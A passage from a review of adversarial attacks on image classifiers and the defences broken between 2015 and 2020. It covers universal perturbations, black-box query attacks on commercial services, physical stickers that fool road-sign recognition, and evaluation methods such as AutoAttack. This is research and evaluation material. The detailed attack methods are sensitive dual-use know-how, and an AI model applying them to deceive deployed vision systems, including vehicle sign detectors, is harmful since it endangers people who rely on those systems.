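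‖v‖_p ≤ ξ  and  P( answer for x + v ≠ answer for x ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ξ is the budget and 1 − δ (here δ is a probability, not a perturbation) is the desired fooling rate.

The algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of pictures. If v already changes the network's answer for a picture, it moves on. Otherwise it uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would do so, adds this to v, and shrinks the result back to the budget if necessary. It repeats these passes through the set until v fools the network on enough of the pictures.

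Universal perturbations computed from 10,000 training pictures, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255, had fooling rates ranging from 77.8 per cent on the network VGG-19 to 93.7 per cent on VGG-F, measured on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. The fooling rate counts every changed answer, including those that were already wrong, so it does not translate directly into lost accuracy. As a rough baseline, random perturbations changed 8 to 10 per cent of answers in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019). Universal perturbations are also easier to see than those computed for a single picture. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that people can often just notice them at this size.

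A perturbation computed from only 500 pictures, fewer than one per ImageNet class, still changed GoogLeNet's classification of more than 30 per cent of new pictures. Shuffling the training pictures led the algorithm to different perturbations, which pointed in almost unrelated directions.

Universal perturbations also transferred between networks, though unevenly. The one computed for VGG-19 changed the predictions of five other networks on 53.6 to 73.5 per cent of pictures, with the highest rate on the similar VGG-16. The one computed for GoogLeNet did so on 39.2 to 46.2 per cent. An attacker can therefore compute one perturbation in advance and add it to any picture without running a network during the attack.

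Classifiers assigned many of the altered pictures to a few "dominant" classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that these classes occupy large regions of the space of pictures. Training VGG-F further on pictures with universal perturbations gave little protection, and a newly computed perturbation still fooled it on 76.2 per cent of pictures.

### Attacking a substitute

An attacker who cannot inspect a network can train another one to imitate it, as Biggio and colleagues had done with malware detectors. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) imitated a deep network using only the labels it returned for their queries, without a large set of training pictures.

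Their attacker begins with a small set of suitable pictures, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit, and asks the target to label them. The attacker trains a substitute on these answers, then makes a new picture from each old one:

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F(x)_y),

where F(x)_y is the substitute's output for the label y that the target gave. This moves x in a direction in which the substitute's answer changes quickly, where more labels should reveal most about the target's boundary. Each round doubles the set. Labels for random noise did not work, probably because noise looks nothing like the pictures the target had learned from.

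The target was a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained automatically on MNIST. Six rounds expanded 100 hand-drawn digits into 6,400 labelled pictures. A substitute trained on them classified only 67 per cent of test digits correctly, yet FGSM perturbations computed on it made MetaMind's classifier misclassify 78.72 per cent of digits. Starting from 150 MNIST test digits instead raised the misclassification rate to 84.24 per cent. The same approach produced rates of 96.19 per cent on a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94 per cent on one hosted by Google.

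A substitute doesn't have to be the same kind of model as the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that neural networks and logistic regression could both serve as substitutes for every type of classifier studied except decision trees.

Conditions favoured the attacker in the tests on MetaMind's classifier, where the budget was 0.3, or about 77 grey levels, and any wrong digit counted as a success. Targeted attacks transferred far less well. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried substitutes on CIFAR-10 in *ZOO* (2017), FGSM perturbations fooled the target on 76.1 per cent of pictures but produced the chosen class on only 11.48 per cent, even though the substitute and the target had the same architecture.

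Transfer remains unreliable between very different networks. In *ARMOR*, Lee, Korgialas and colleagues (2026) attacked three detectors of AI-generated images, aiming to make fakes pass as real. They computed perturbations on two convolutional networks and applied them to a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. Four standard transfer attacks with a budget of 8/255 fooled one of the convolutional networks on more than 90 per cent of fakes, but fooled the transformer on only 4 to 15 per cent.

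Lee and colleagues proposed a new attack that reached 39.6 per cent by mixing three kinds of perturbation. They describe the transformer as inaccessible to the attacker, but the formula for choosing the mixture includes the transformer's output, so the 39.6 per cent does not measure transfer alone.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

If a service returns class probabilities, an attacker can measure the gradient instead of relying on a substitute. For pixel value i, the attacker raises it slightly in one query and lowers it by the same amount in another:

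slope_i ≈ ( f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i) ) / 2h.

Here h is a small number and e_i stands for a change to value i alone. In the four-pixel classifier, dog leads ship by 378.65 points when the first pixel is 57 and by 375.65 points when it is 55. Dividing the 3-point difference by the 2-unit change in the pixel gives the slope of 1.5 without using the weights.

Estimating the slope for one value takes two queries. An input picture for Inception-v3 has 268,203 values, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. Chen and colleagues' ZOO attack avoids computing full gradients by estimating the slopes of 128 values at each step and updating only those. On large pictures it first searches for a coarse perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to fit. It can then move to finer grids and concentrate on the regions that have already changed most.

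On CIFAR-10, ZOO found untargeted perturbations for every picture, with an average ℓ2 length of 0.20, compared with 0.18 for the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack. On Inception-v3, it succeeded on 88.9 per cent of pictures within 1,500 steps, or up to 384,000 queries, but its perturbations were about three times as long as those of the white-box attack. A hard targeted attack, which made the classifier label a bagel as a grand piano, first succeeded after 15,227 steps, or about 3.9 million queries.

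Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, reduced the cost by changing all the pixels in each query. Their method, based on natural evolution strategies (NES), draws n random patterns u₁ to uₙ, each as large as the picture. It queries the network with each pattern added and then subtracted, and combines the results:

gradient ≈ 1/(2nσ) · Σ [ P(t | x + σuᵢ) − P(t | x − σuᵢ) ] · uᵢ.

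The number σ sets the strength of the patterns, and P(t | x) is the probability of the target class. A pattern gets a positive weight in the sum if adding it raises this probability and subtracting it lowers it, a negative weight if the reverse is true, and zero weight if it makes no difference. The sum points roughly along the true gradient, even with far fewer patterns than pixel values. A rough estimate is enough because the attacker uses only its signs, in a series of small steps that stay within the budget (PGD).

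Ilyas and colleagues tested targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13 grey levels:

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

An attacker who sees only the top label and its probability learns nothing about the target class by querying the original picture. The attack therefore starts from a picture of the target class and gradually moves it towards the original while keeping the target class as the top label. Ilyas and colleagues used this approach for the first targeted attack on Google's commercial image-labelling service, which returned at most ten labels with scores that were not probabilities.

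Query counts matter because services charge for queries and may limit them. Ilyas and colleagues quote a price of $2.40 per thousand queries for one commercial image filter. At that price, the three attacks would cost about $28, $119 and $6,500 per picture. NES works better on some networks than on others. *NATTACK* (2019) suggests that NES's estimates become unstable when a network's output changes abruptly.

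Later attackers found they could work without a gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts by adding vertical stripes that change every value by +ε or −ε. At each step it picks a square at a random position, resets the perturbation in each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε, and keeps the result only if it reduces the correct class's lead over the other classes. The squares shrink as the search goes on.

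For untargeted attacks on ImageNet networks, Square Attack needed between a third and just over half as many queries as the previous best method, averaging below 200 per picture. These figures are not directly comparable with the 11,550 queries for NES, because NES had to make the network choose one particular class out of a thousand. Square Attack also sometimes beat white-box attacks because it still works when a network's gradients are useless, and for that reason it became one of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

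### Attacks from labels alone

Many services return only a label, and a small change to the picture usually doesn't alter it. Queries near the original therefore don't show an attacker which changes would bring the network closer to an error. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from a picture that the network already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves it closer to the original while keeping the answer wrong.

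In each step, the attacker first makes a random move that keeps the image at the same distance from the original, then checks the label. If the label is still wrong, the attacker moves the image slightly towards the original and checks again. The attacker undoes any move that restores the correct label. The attack adjusts its step size so that about half of the random moves succeed, which indicates that the boundary is nearly flat at that scale. For a targeted attack, the attacker starts from any picture of the target class.

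The final perturbations were about as small as those of white-box attacks. On Inception-v3, the median squared change per value was 6.5 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ for DeepFool and 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ for the Carlini–Wagner attack at its default settings. Brendel and colleagues also used the attack on two commercial models, which recognised brands and celebrities.

The random walk wastes many queries. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) instead uses labels to estimate a gradient. As *Back in Black* (2021) explains, the attack first finds the boundary by binary search between the original picture and a misclassified one. It then makes small random changes at the boundary and notes which give a wrong label. The average of those changes points towards the misclassified region, so the attacker can step into it and search again for a boundary point closer to the original.

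HopSkipJump needed significantly fewer queries than the Boundary Attack. *ADBA* (2024) reduces the number further by comparing two directions at a single well-chosen distance instead of locating the boundary precisely along each. It outperformed four leading label-only attacks on six ImageNet networks. Hiding the scores therefore increases the number of queries an attack needs, but does not prevent the attack.

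### Printed pictures and solid objects

All these attackers could set pixel values directly. An attacker who alters a real object has less control, because the camera, lighting and viewing angle change what the classifier receives. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed perturbed ImageNet pictures, photographed the printouts with a phone and classified the photographs with Inception-v3. The network classified about 36 per cent of the photographs correctly when the pictures had FGSM perturbations of 16/255, compared with about 80 per cent for photographs of unaltered pictures.

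Perturbations from a more refined attack that takes many small steps survived being photographed less well than those from FGSM, probably because they depended on finer detail. Making a perturbation as small as possible can therefore make it fragile. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) likewise note in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* that physical attacks need stronger perturbations than digital ones.

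Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) doubted that such attacks threatened cars. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, they photographed adversarially perturbed prints of stop signs from various distances and angles, and found that most perturbations worked in only some of the photographs. They argued that a moving car's camera captures a sign many times, so the correct readings should outnumber the wrong ones.

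Their perturbations, however, came from methods that consider only one view. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built the changes of view into the attack. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for the picture x' that solves

maximise  E_T [ log P(t | T(x')) ]  while keeping T(x') close to T(x) on average,

where T is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of distance or a change of lighting, and E_T is the average over such transformations. At each step the attacker draws a sample of transformations, computes the gradient through each one and follows the average.

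For solid objects, the transformations include rendering a three-dimensional model from a random viewpoint, and the attacker alters the colours on the model's surface. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle coloured to make Inception-v3 classify it as a rifle. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the network classified it as a rifle 82 times, as another wrong object 16 times and correctly twice. A baseball coloured to be classified as an espresso was less successful, with 59 photographs classified as espresso and 10 classified correctly.

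An adversarial patch drops the requirement that the change be hard to see. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) let the attacker change the pixels in one small region without limit, and optimised them to work on average across many pictures, positions, sizes and rotations. The resulting colourful sticker works in scenes the attacker has never seen. The network VGG-16 classified a banana on a table as "banana" with 97 per cent confidence, but as "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence when the sticker was placed beside it.

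Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) applied similar ideas to road signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They computed a perturbation that worked across many photographs of a stop sign, confined it to a few rectangles and favoured colours a printer can reproduce. The resulting black and white stickers could pass for graffiti. A sign classifier read the altered sign as a 45 mph speed limit in every stationary test photograph and in 84.8 per cent of the frames they sampled from a moving car.

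This answered the claim that movement alone defeats such attacks, but only for a classifier that receives a picture already cropped to the sign. A car must first find the sign in the whole scene, using an object detector. In a second 2017 paper, Lu and colleagues replied that two standard detectors still recognised the stickered stop signs. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues designed stickers specifically to fool one of these detectors, YOLO. In outdoor video, a newer version, YOLOv2, missed the stop sign in 63.5 per cent of frames with the stickers and 72.5 per cent with a full-size poster covering the sign.

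A car can still detect a sign even if it misreads a high share of the frames. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested published attacks on commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular system, but success rates across the systems were much lower than earlier research had suggested. A likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. To hide a stop sign from such a system, an attacker must prevent detection throughout the car's approach, since a single correct reading can be enough for the system to store the sign.

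## Defences that failed and how evaluation changed, 2015 to 2020

Researchers proposed many defences in these years, and stronger or better-adapted attacks broke most of them. Designers had usually tested their defences with attacks written before those defences existed. These attacks often failed for superficial reasons that an attacker who knew how the defence worked could get around.

### Defensive distillation

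In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), the defence adapts a technique for compressing large networks. It relies on a version of the softmax that divides every logit z by a constant T, called the temperature:

F(x)_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T).

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 at a temperature of 1, but 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 at a temperature of 100. The defence has four steps:

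1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training pictures and record its probabilities as "soft labels". A handwritten 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new pictures.

Papernot and colleagues expected the soft labels to stop the network from fitting its training pictures too tightly and so make its output smoother around them. They tested the defence with their own earlier attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which uses gradients to choose a few pixels and turns them fully on or off. The defence cut JSMA's success rate from 95.89 to 0.45 per cent on MNIST and from 87.89 to 5.11 per cent on CIFAR-10. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016), Papernot and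 McDaniel reported that the defence also stopped FGSM.

The change in temperature between training and use shrank the attacker's gradients by a factor of up to 10³⁰, which Papernot and colleagues took as a sign of smoothness. A network trained at a temperature of 100 must produce logits about 100 times larger to reach the same probabilities, so logits of 4, 1 and 0 become roughly 400, 100 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the second class has a probability of about e⁻³⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹³⁰, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. Small changes to the picture leave the probabilities at exactly 1, 0 and 0, so the gradient is also zero. But multiplying all the logits by 100 does not move the boundary between the classes, so the adversarial examples remain.

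Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, undid distillation's effect on the gradient by dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T before computing it. With this and two smaller changes, JSMA made the distilled network output the chosen wrong digit for 96.4 per cent of MNIST pictures, changing 36 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86 per cent of pictures against an ordinary network, but the comparison is not entirely fair because Carlini and Wagner had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

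The later Carlini–Wagner attacks, which work on logits rather than probabilities, succeeded on every picture in all three norms against distilled networks. Distillation raised the average ℓ2 length of the perturbations for a random target class from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, but 0.60 is still less than three grey levels per value if spread evenly. FGSM kept failing even after the division by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

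*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) concedes that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a variant. Researchers call this kind of failure gradient masking, because the defence deprives the attacker of useful gradients but does not remove the adversarial examples.

### Ten detectors

Other researchers tried to detect and reject attacked pictures instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. They first attacked the classifier as if the detector did not exist, then designed an attack for each detector that caught the resulting pictures. "False alarms" in the table are ordinary pictures that the detector rejected.

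| What the detector relied on | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knew it |
|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Caught 98.5% on MNIST | Always evaded, with perturbations 10% longer |
| A second network trained to spot attacked pictures | Caught 98% on MNIST | Always evaded, with perturbations about 10% longer |
| A network reading the classifier's inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Evaded, with perturbations 34% longer |
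| Unusual variation in directions where pictures rarely vary | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Evaded by avoiding those directions |
| Classifying from only the main directions of variation | Not tested separately | Less robust than an ordinary convolutional network |
| The main directions of variation in the inner layers | First stage caught 62% on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | No special attack needed |
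| A statistical comparison of two sets of pictures | Missed the attacks on both datasets | No special attack needed |
| Distance from training pictures in the last hidden layer | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Evaded on MNIST, with perturbations 86% longer |
| Disagreement between randomly thinned copies of the network | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Evaded 98% of the time, with perturbations 80% longer on MNIST and five times longer on CIFAR-10 |
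| Blurring the picture before classifying it | Undid 80% of low-confidence attacks | Evaded with perturbations no longer than before |

The first three detectors had caught nearly all pictures attacked with FGSM or JSMA. Against the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the first two had to reject 40 per cent of ordinary pictures to catch 70 per cent of attacked ones.

To evade the second detector, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier into a single function with an eleventh class, "adversarial". They set the logit of this class to

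(D(x) + 1) × the highest of the ten ordinary logits,

where D(x) is positive if the detector suspects an attack and negative if it does not. The eleventh class therefore wins exactly when the detector raises an alarm. An attacker who makes the merged function output one of the ten ordinary classes has fooled the classifier and the detector together.

Some detectors relied on a quirk of MNIST. The outer pixels of a digit image are almost always black, but a typical attack gives them small positive values. The fourth detector in the table responded to this difference, which does not exist on CIFAR-10.

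The detector based on dropout came closest to succeeding. Dropout switches off random units in the network, and the detector rejects pictures on which the resulting copies disagree. The merged-function attack alone would have made the detector look much stronger than it was. The detector still caught 60 per cent of attacked pictures, because the measure of disagreement was hard to optimise. Carlini and Wagner then tried a simpler objective. They sampled several copies and looked for one perturbation that made all of them output the target class, which left little disagreement to detect.

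### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018 designers routinely tested their defences with strong iterative attacks, and several new defences seemed to withstand them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They took every paper that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the design of the defence itself deprives the attacker of useful gradients. This happens in three ways:

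- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the defence includes a step with no useful slope, such as rounding, or suffers from numerical errors.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that change the picture or the network at random. A gradient computed for one random draw may be a poor guide to the next.
- **Exploding or vanishing gradients** come from defences that run a network many times in a row, feeding each output into the next run. The gradient through such a long chain can become enormous or shrink almost to zero.

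Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs:

- One-step attacks work better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box ones.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation succeed less than 100 per cent of the time.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

None of this should happen if the white-box attack is working properly, since a white-box attacker has more information than the others and a larger budget only adds options. A defence can mask gradients without showing any of these signs.

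For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose that a defence g processes the picture before the classifier f sees it, and that g(x) stays close to x. The attacker runs the real defence when computing the classifier's output, but pretends that g changes nothing when computing the gradient:

gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at the point g(x).

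Suppose a defence for the four-pixel classifier rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 50. The picture (56, 231, 24, 2) becomes (50, 250, 0, 0), with a dog score of 403.2. Raising or lowering any pixel by less than 1 leaves the rounded picture unchanged, so every slope is zero and an ordinary attack stops immediately. A BPDA attacker instead uses the classifier's own slopes, 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, and darkens the first three pixels. Once the second pixel has fallen from 231 to 224, it rounds to 200 instead of 250, and the dog score drops by 65 points. Without the defence, the same change to that pixel would have lowered the score by only 9.1 points.

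If g changes the picture's form too much for this shortcut, the attacker substitutes a smooth function that resembles g, again only when computing the gradient. Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers reported 50 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, and 80 per cent when they combined it with adversarial training. Their own results already showed one of the warning signs, since perturbations transferred from another network reduced the 80 per cent to 67. BPDA reduced accuracy to 0 per cent for the encoding alone and 30 per cent for the combination. The combination was weaker than adversarial training alone because the network had trained against an attack that the encoding had weakened.

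Attackers can deal with defences that rely on randomness by averaging gradients over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. One such defence resizes and pads each picture at random. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried it out and reduced the accuracy from 32.8 per cent to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials. Averaging ten gradients at each step was enough to defeat stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off units in the network.

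Some defences use a long chain of computations to move each picture towards a set of "natural" ones. An attacker can avoid this chain by searching only among pictures that the defence leaves unchanged. The attacker writes the picture as x = h(z), where h produces only such pictures, and adjusts z.

The table gives the accuracy that remained for each defence without added adversarial training. Budgets are in the ℓ∞ norm unless marked.

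| Defence | Gradient problem | Dataset and budget | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 0% |
| Compressing or reassembling the picture | Shattered | ImageNet, ℓ2 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | Shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, 0.031 | 0% |
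| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST, ℓ2 | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues count six of the seven as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. They could not refute the claims for the last two defences, both forms of adversarial training, though the claim for the cascade version was only 16 per cent. The local intrinsic dimensionality detector was not intended as a defence, and it missed high-confidence adversarial examples computed without any attempt to evade it.

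### Adaptive attacks that were not adaptive enough

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. Almost no papers on defences included tests against such attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues asked whether those tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defences accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS and reported that they had circumvented all of them. Because they chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, this result is not an estimate of the failure rate for the whole field.

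One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, is designed to break gradients. Each layer passes on only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are the largest, so the loss jumps abruptly. The gradient describes the slope between jumps but gives no information about the loss beyond the next jump.

The designers had tested the defence with 20 to 40 gradient steps and no repeated attempts. For black-box attacks, they relied on transfer from a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest kind, and did not try attacks that query the network directly. Tramèr and colleagues point out that query attacks can do much better than transfer attacks, which usually succeed less than half the time, even between networks of the same design.

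Tramèr and colleagues averaged the slope over 20,000 random perturbations around the image, which smoothed out the jumps. After 100 attack steps, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from a reported 13.1 per cent to zero for the plain network, and from 50.0 to 0.16 per cent for the adversarially trained one. As with thermometer encoding, the defence had undone the benefit of adversarial training.

The designers of another defence, *The Odds are Odd*, had written an adaptive attack of their own. This defence detects adversarial examples by adding random noise to a picture and checking how the logits change. If the classifier answers y, the defence computes for every other class i

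average of (z_i − z_y) with noise  +  (z_y − z_i) without noise,

and rejects the picture if the sum is too high for any class. Suppose that the right class leads by 10 points on an ordinary picture and by 9 with noise. The sum is −9 + 10 = 1, which is unremarkable. A PGD attack makes the classifier extremely confident, so the wrong class might lead by 40 points without noise and 15 with it, for a sum of 25. A Carlini–Wagner attack typically stops just past the boundary, where noise easily changes the answer back. There the wrong class might lead by 0.1 points without noise and trail by 12 with it, for a sum of 12.1.

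The designers knew their defence was random, so they averaged the PGD attack's gradient over the noise. This made the wrong answer more stable under noise, but they left the attack's objective unchanged, so it still maximised confidence, which the detector was designed to detect.

Tramèr and colleagues gave the attack a different objective. They took an ordinary picture x_t from another class and searched for an x' that minimised

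‖z(x') − z(x_t)‖₂²,

so that the attacked picture would have the logits of an ordinary one. The designers had reported catching 71.4 per cent of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17 per cent of the pictures, or 10 per cent when it used ten kinds of noise. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the new objective over the noise, it caught none.

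A third defence combined several networks through an error-correcting code. Its designers measured nearly 40 per cent accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. With that budget an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey, so no classifier can get more than about 10 per cent right on ten equally common classes. The result was a sign that their attack was too weak, but the designers cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking. Their code applied one logarithm after another in a way that made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary steps, added some standard refinements to the attack, and reduced the accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from a reported 57 per cent to under 5 per cent.

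Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to attack the thirteen defences. Many designers had tested their defence with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without considering how to adapt it to their own. The designers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks by Tramèr and colleagues worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences.

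### AutoAttack

A month later, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed an automatic test, AutoAttack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They presented it as a minimum test that every new defence should pass, not as a definitive measure of robustness.

Most designers at the time relied on PGD, which repeats the step

x ← P( x + η · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y)) ),

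where η is the step size and P moves the picture back within the budget if it has left it. Croce and Hein identified two common reasons for its failures. A fixed step size often lets the loss level off after a few steps, so running the attack for longer barely helps. The usual loss also has a vanishing gradient when the network is very confident, as with defensive distillation.

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

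- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that uses the usual cross-entropy loss and adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and it then resumes from the best picture found so far.
- **APGD-DLR** uses the same procedure with a new loss, the difference of logits ratio, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
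- **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, again for nine target classes.
- **Square Attack** makes up to 5,000 queries without using gradients.

The new loss divides the lead of the correct class y by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

DLR = −( z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i ) / ( z_first − z_third ).

With logits of 9, 4 and 1 and the first class correct, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is −(9 − 4)/(9 − 1) = −0.625. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves this value unchanged, so a defence can no longer hide the gradient by scaling its logits. The version that targets a chosen class has a slightly different denominator.

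A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using different kinds of attack matters because a defence may stop one kind and not another, as these CIFAR-10 results show. The figures are the percentages of test pictures still classified correctly, at perturbation budgets of 8/255 or 0.031.

| Defence | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
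| Adversarial training with PGD | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues' 2019 network, with very large logits | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of 49 models without random components, and the results for that one differed by 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For defences with random components, they averaged over repeated runs and found a lower accuracy than the original paper for every one.

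AutoAttack was not tailored to any particular defence, so these results suggest that badly configured attacks caused much of the overestimation. However, its result for k-winners-take-all also supports Tramèr and colleagues' argument for designing attacks around each defence. AutoAttack showed that the defence was far weaker than reported but left it with 18.5 per cent accuracy, whereas their purpose-built attack left a similar network with 0.16 per cent.

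### The founding rules of RobustBench

In October 2020 Croce, Hein and others built the RobustBench ranking around AutoAttack. To keep the comparison fair, they accepted only classifiers that an automatic test could judge reasonably well. A classifier had to have gradients that were not zero almost everywhere, give the same output each time it received the same image, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude many of the defences that obfuscate gradients in the ways Athalye and colleagues described. They also exclude any random or iterative defence that might work, so the designers of such defences must support their claims with an adaptive attack.

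A score can also be corrected downwards. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench lists a model's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved. By 2022 the ranking covered more than 120 models.

### The limits of a fixed test

Designers can run AutoAttack repeatedly while they develop a defence and keep the version with the highest score. That version may be more robust, or it may only be good at stopping AutoAttack's four attacks. Athalye and colleagues had compared a final adaptive attack to measuring a model's accuracy on test data. By that analogy, an attack used repeatedly during development is more like training data, so a high score against it is weaker evidence of robustness.

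Talluri's review of the evaluation literature, *AUTO-ART* (2026), lists the reliability of fixed tests as an open dispute, since new attacks can reorder a ranking. One such attack, Margin Decomposition, did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It addresses imbalanced gradients, where one term in the loss has a much larger gradient than another and pulls the attack in a poor direction. This result shows that AutoAttack overestimates robustness for many models, but not that their designers overfitted to it. A larger gap between the two attacks' results on defences developed with AutoAttack than on earlier defences would be evidence of overfitting.

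Standard evaluations can give misleading results even for well-established methods. Talluri cites 2025 work by Li and colleagues, which found that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masks gradients under certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and the weight given to robustness. Whether a defence masks gradients may therefore depend on its training settings, so testing one trained network is not enough to judge the method.

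One response, described in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, is a program that searches for an effective combination of attacks instead of using the same four settings each time. It builds these combinations from AutoAttack's components, though, so it may fail in the same cases. Talluri instead proposes a quick screening before the full test to measure how well a network separates the classes internally and whether an attack has converged. The screening's ranking of CIFAR-10 models largely agreed with AutoAttack's, with a rank correlation of at least 0.81, where 1 would mean identical order. But this agreement does not show where AutoAttack is wrong.

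An evaluation can track how an attack progresses as well as whether it succeeds. Durgule recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel pictures of clothing, using 3,000 correctly classified pictures for each network. Adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies had similar loss curves, and their gradient directions were similarly steady from step to step, so smooth progress is a poor guide to how robust a network is. The number of steps before the first wrong answer separated the networks more clearly, but they all had the same design, with only two convolutional layers, and larger networks may behave differently.

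## Training on attacked images, 2017 to 2026

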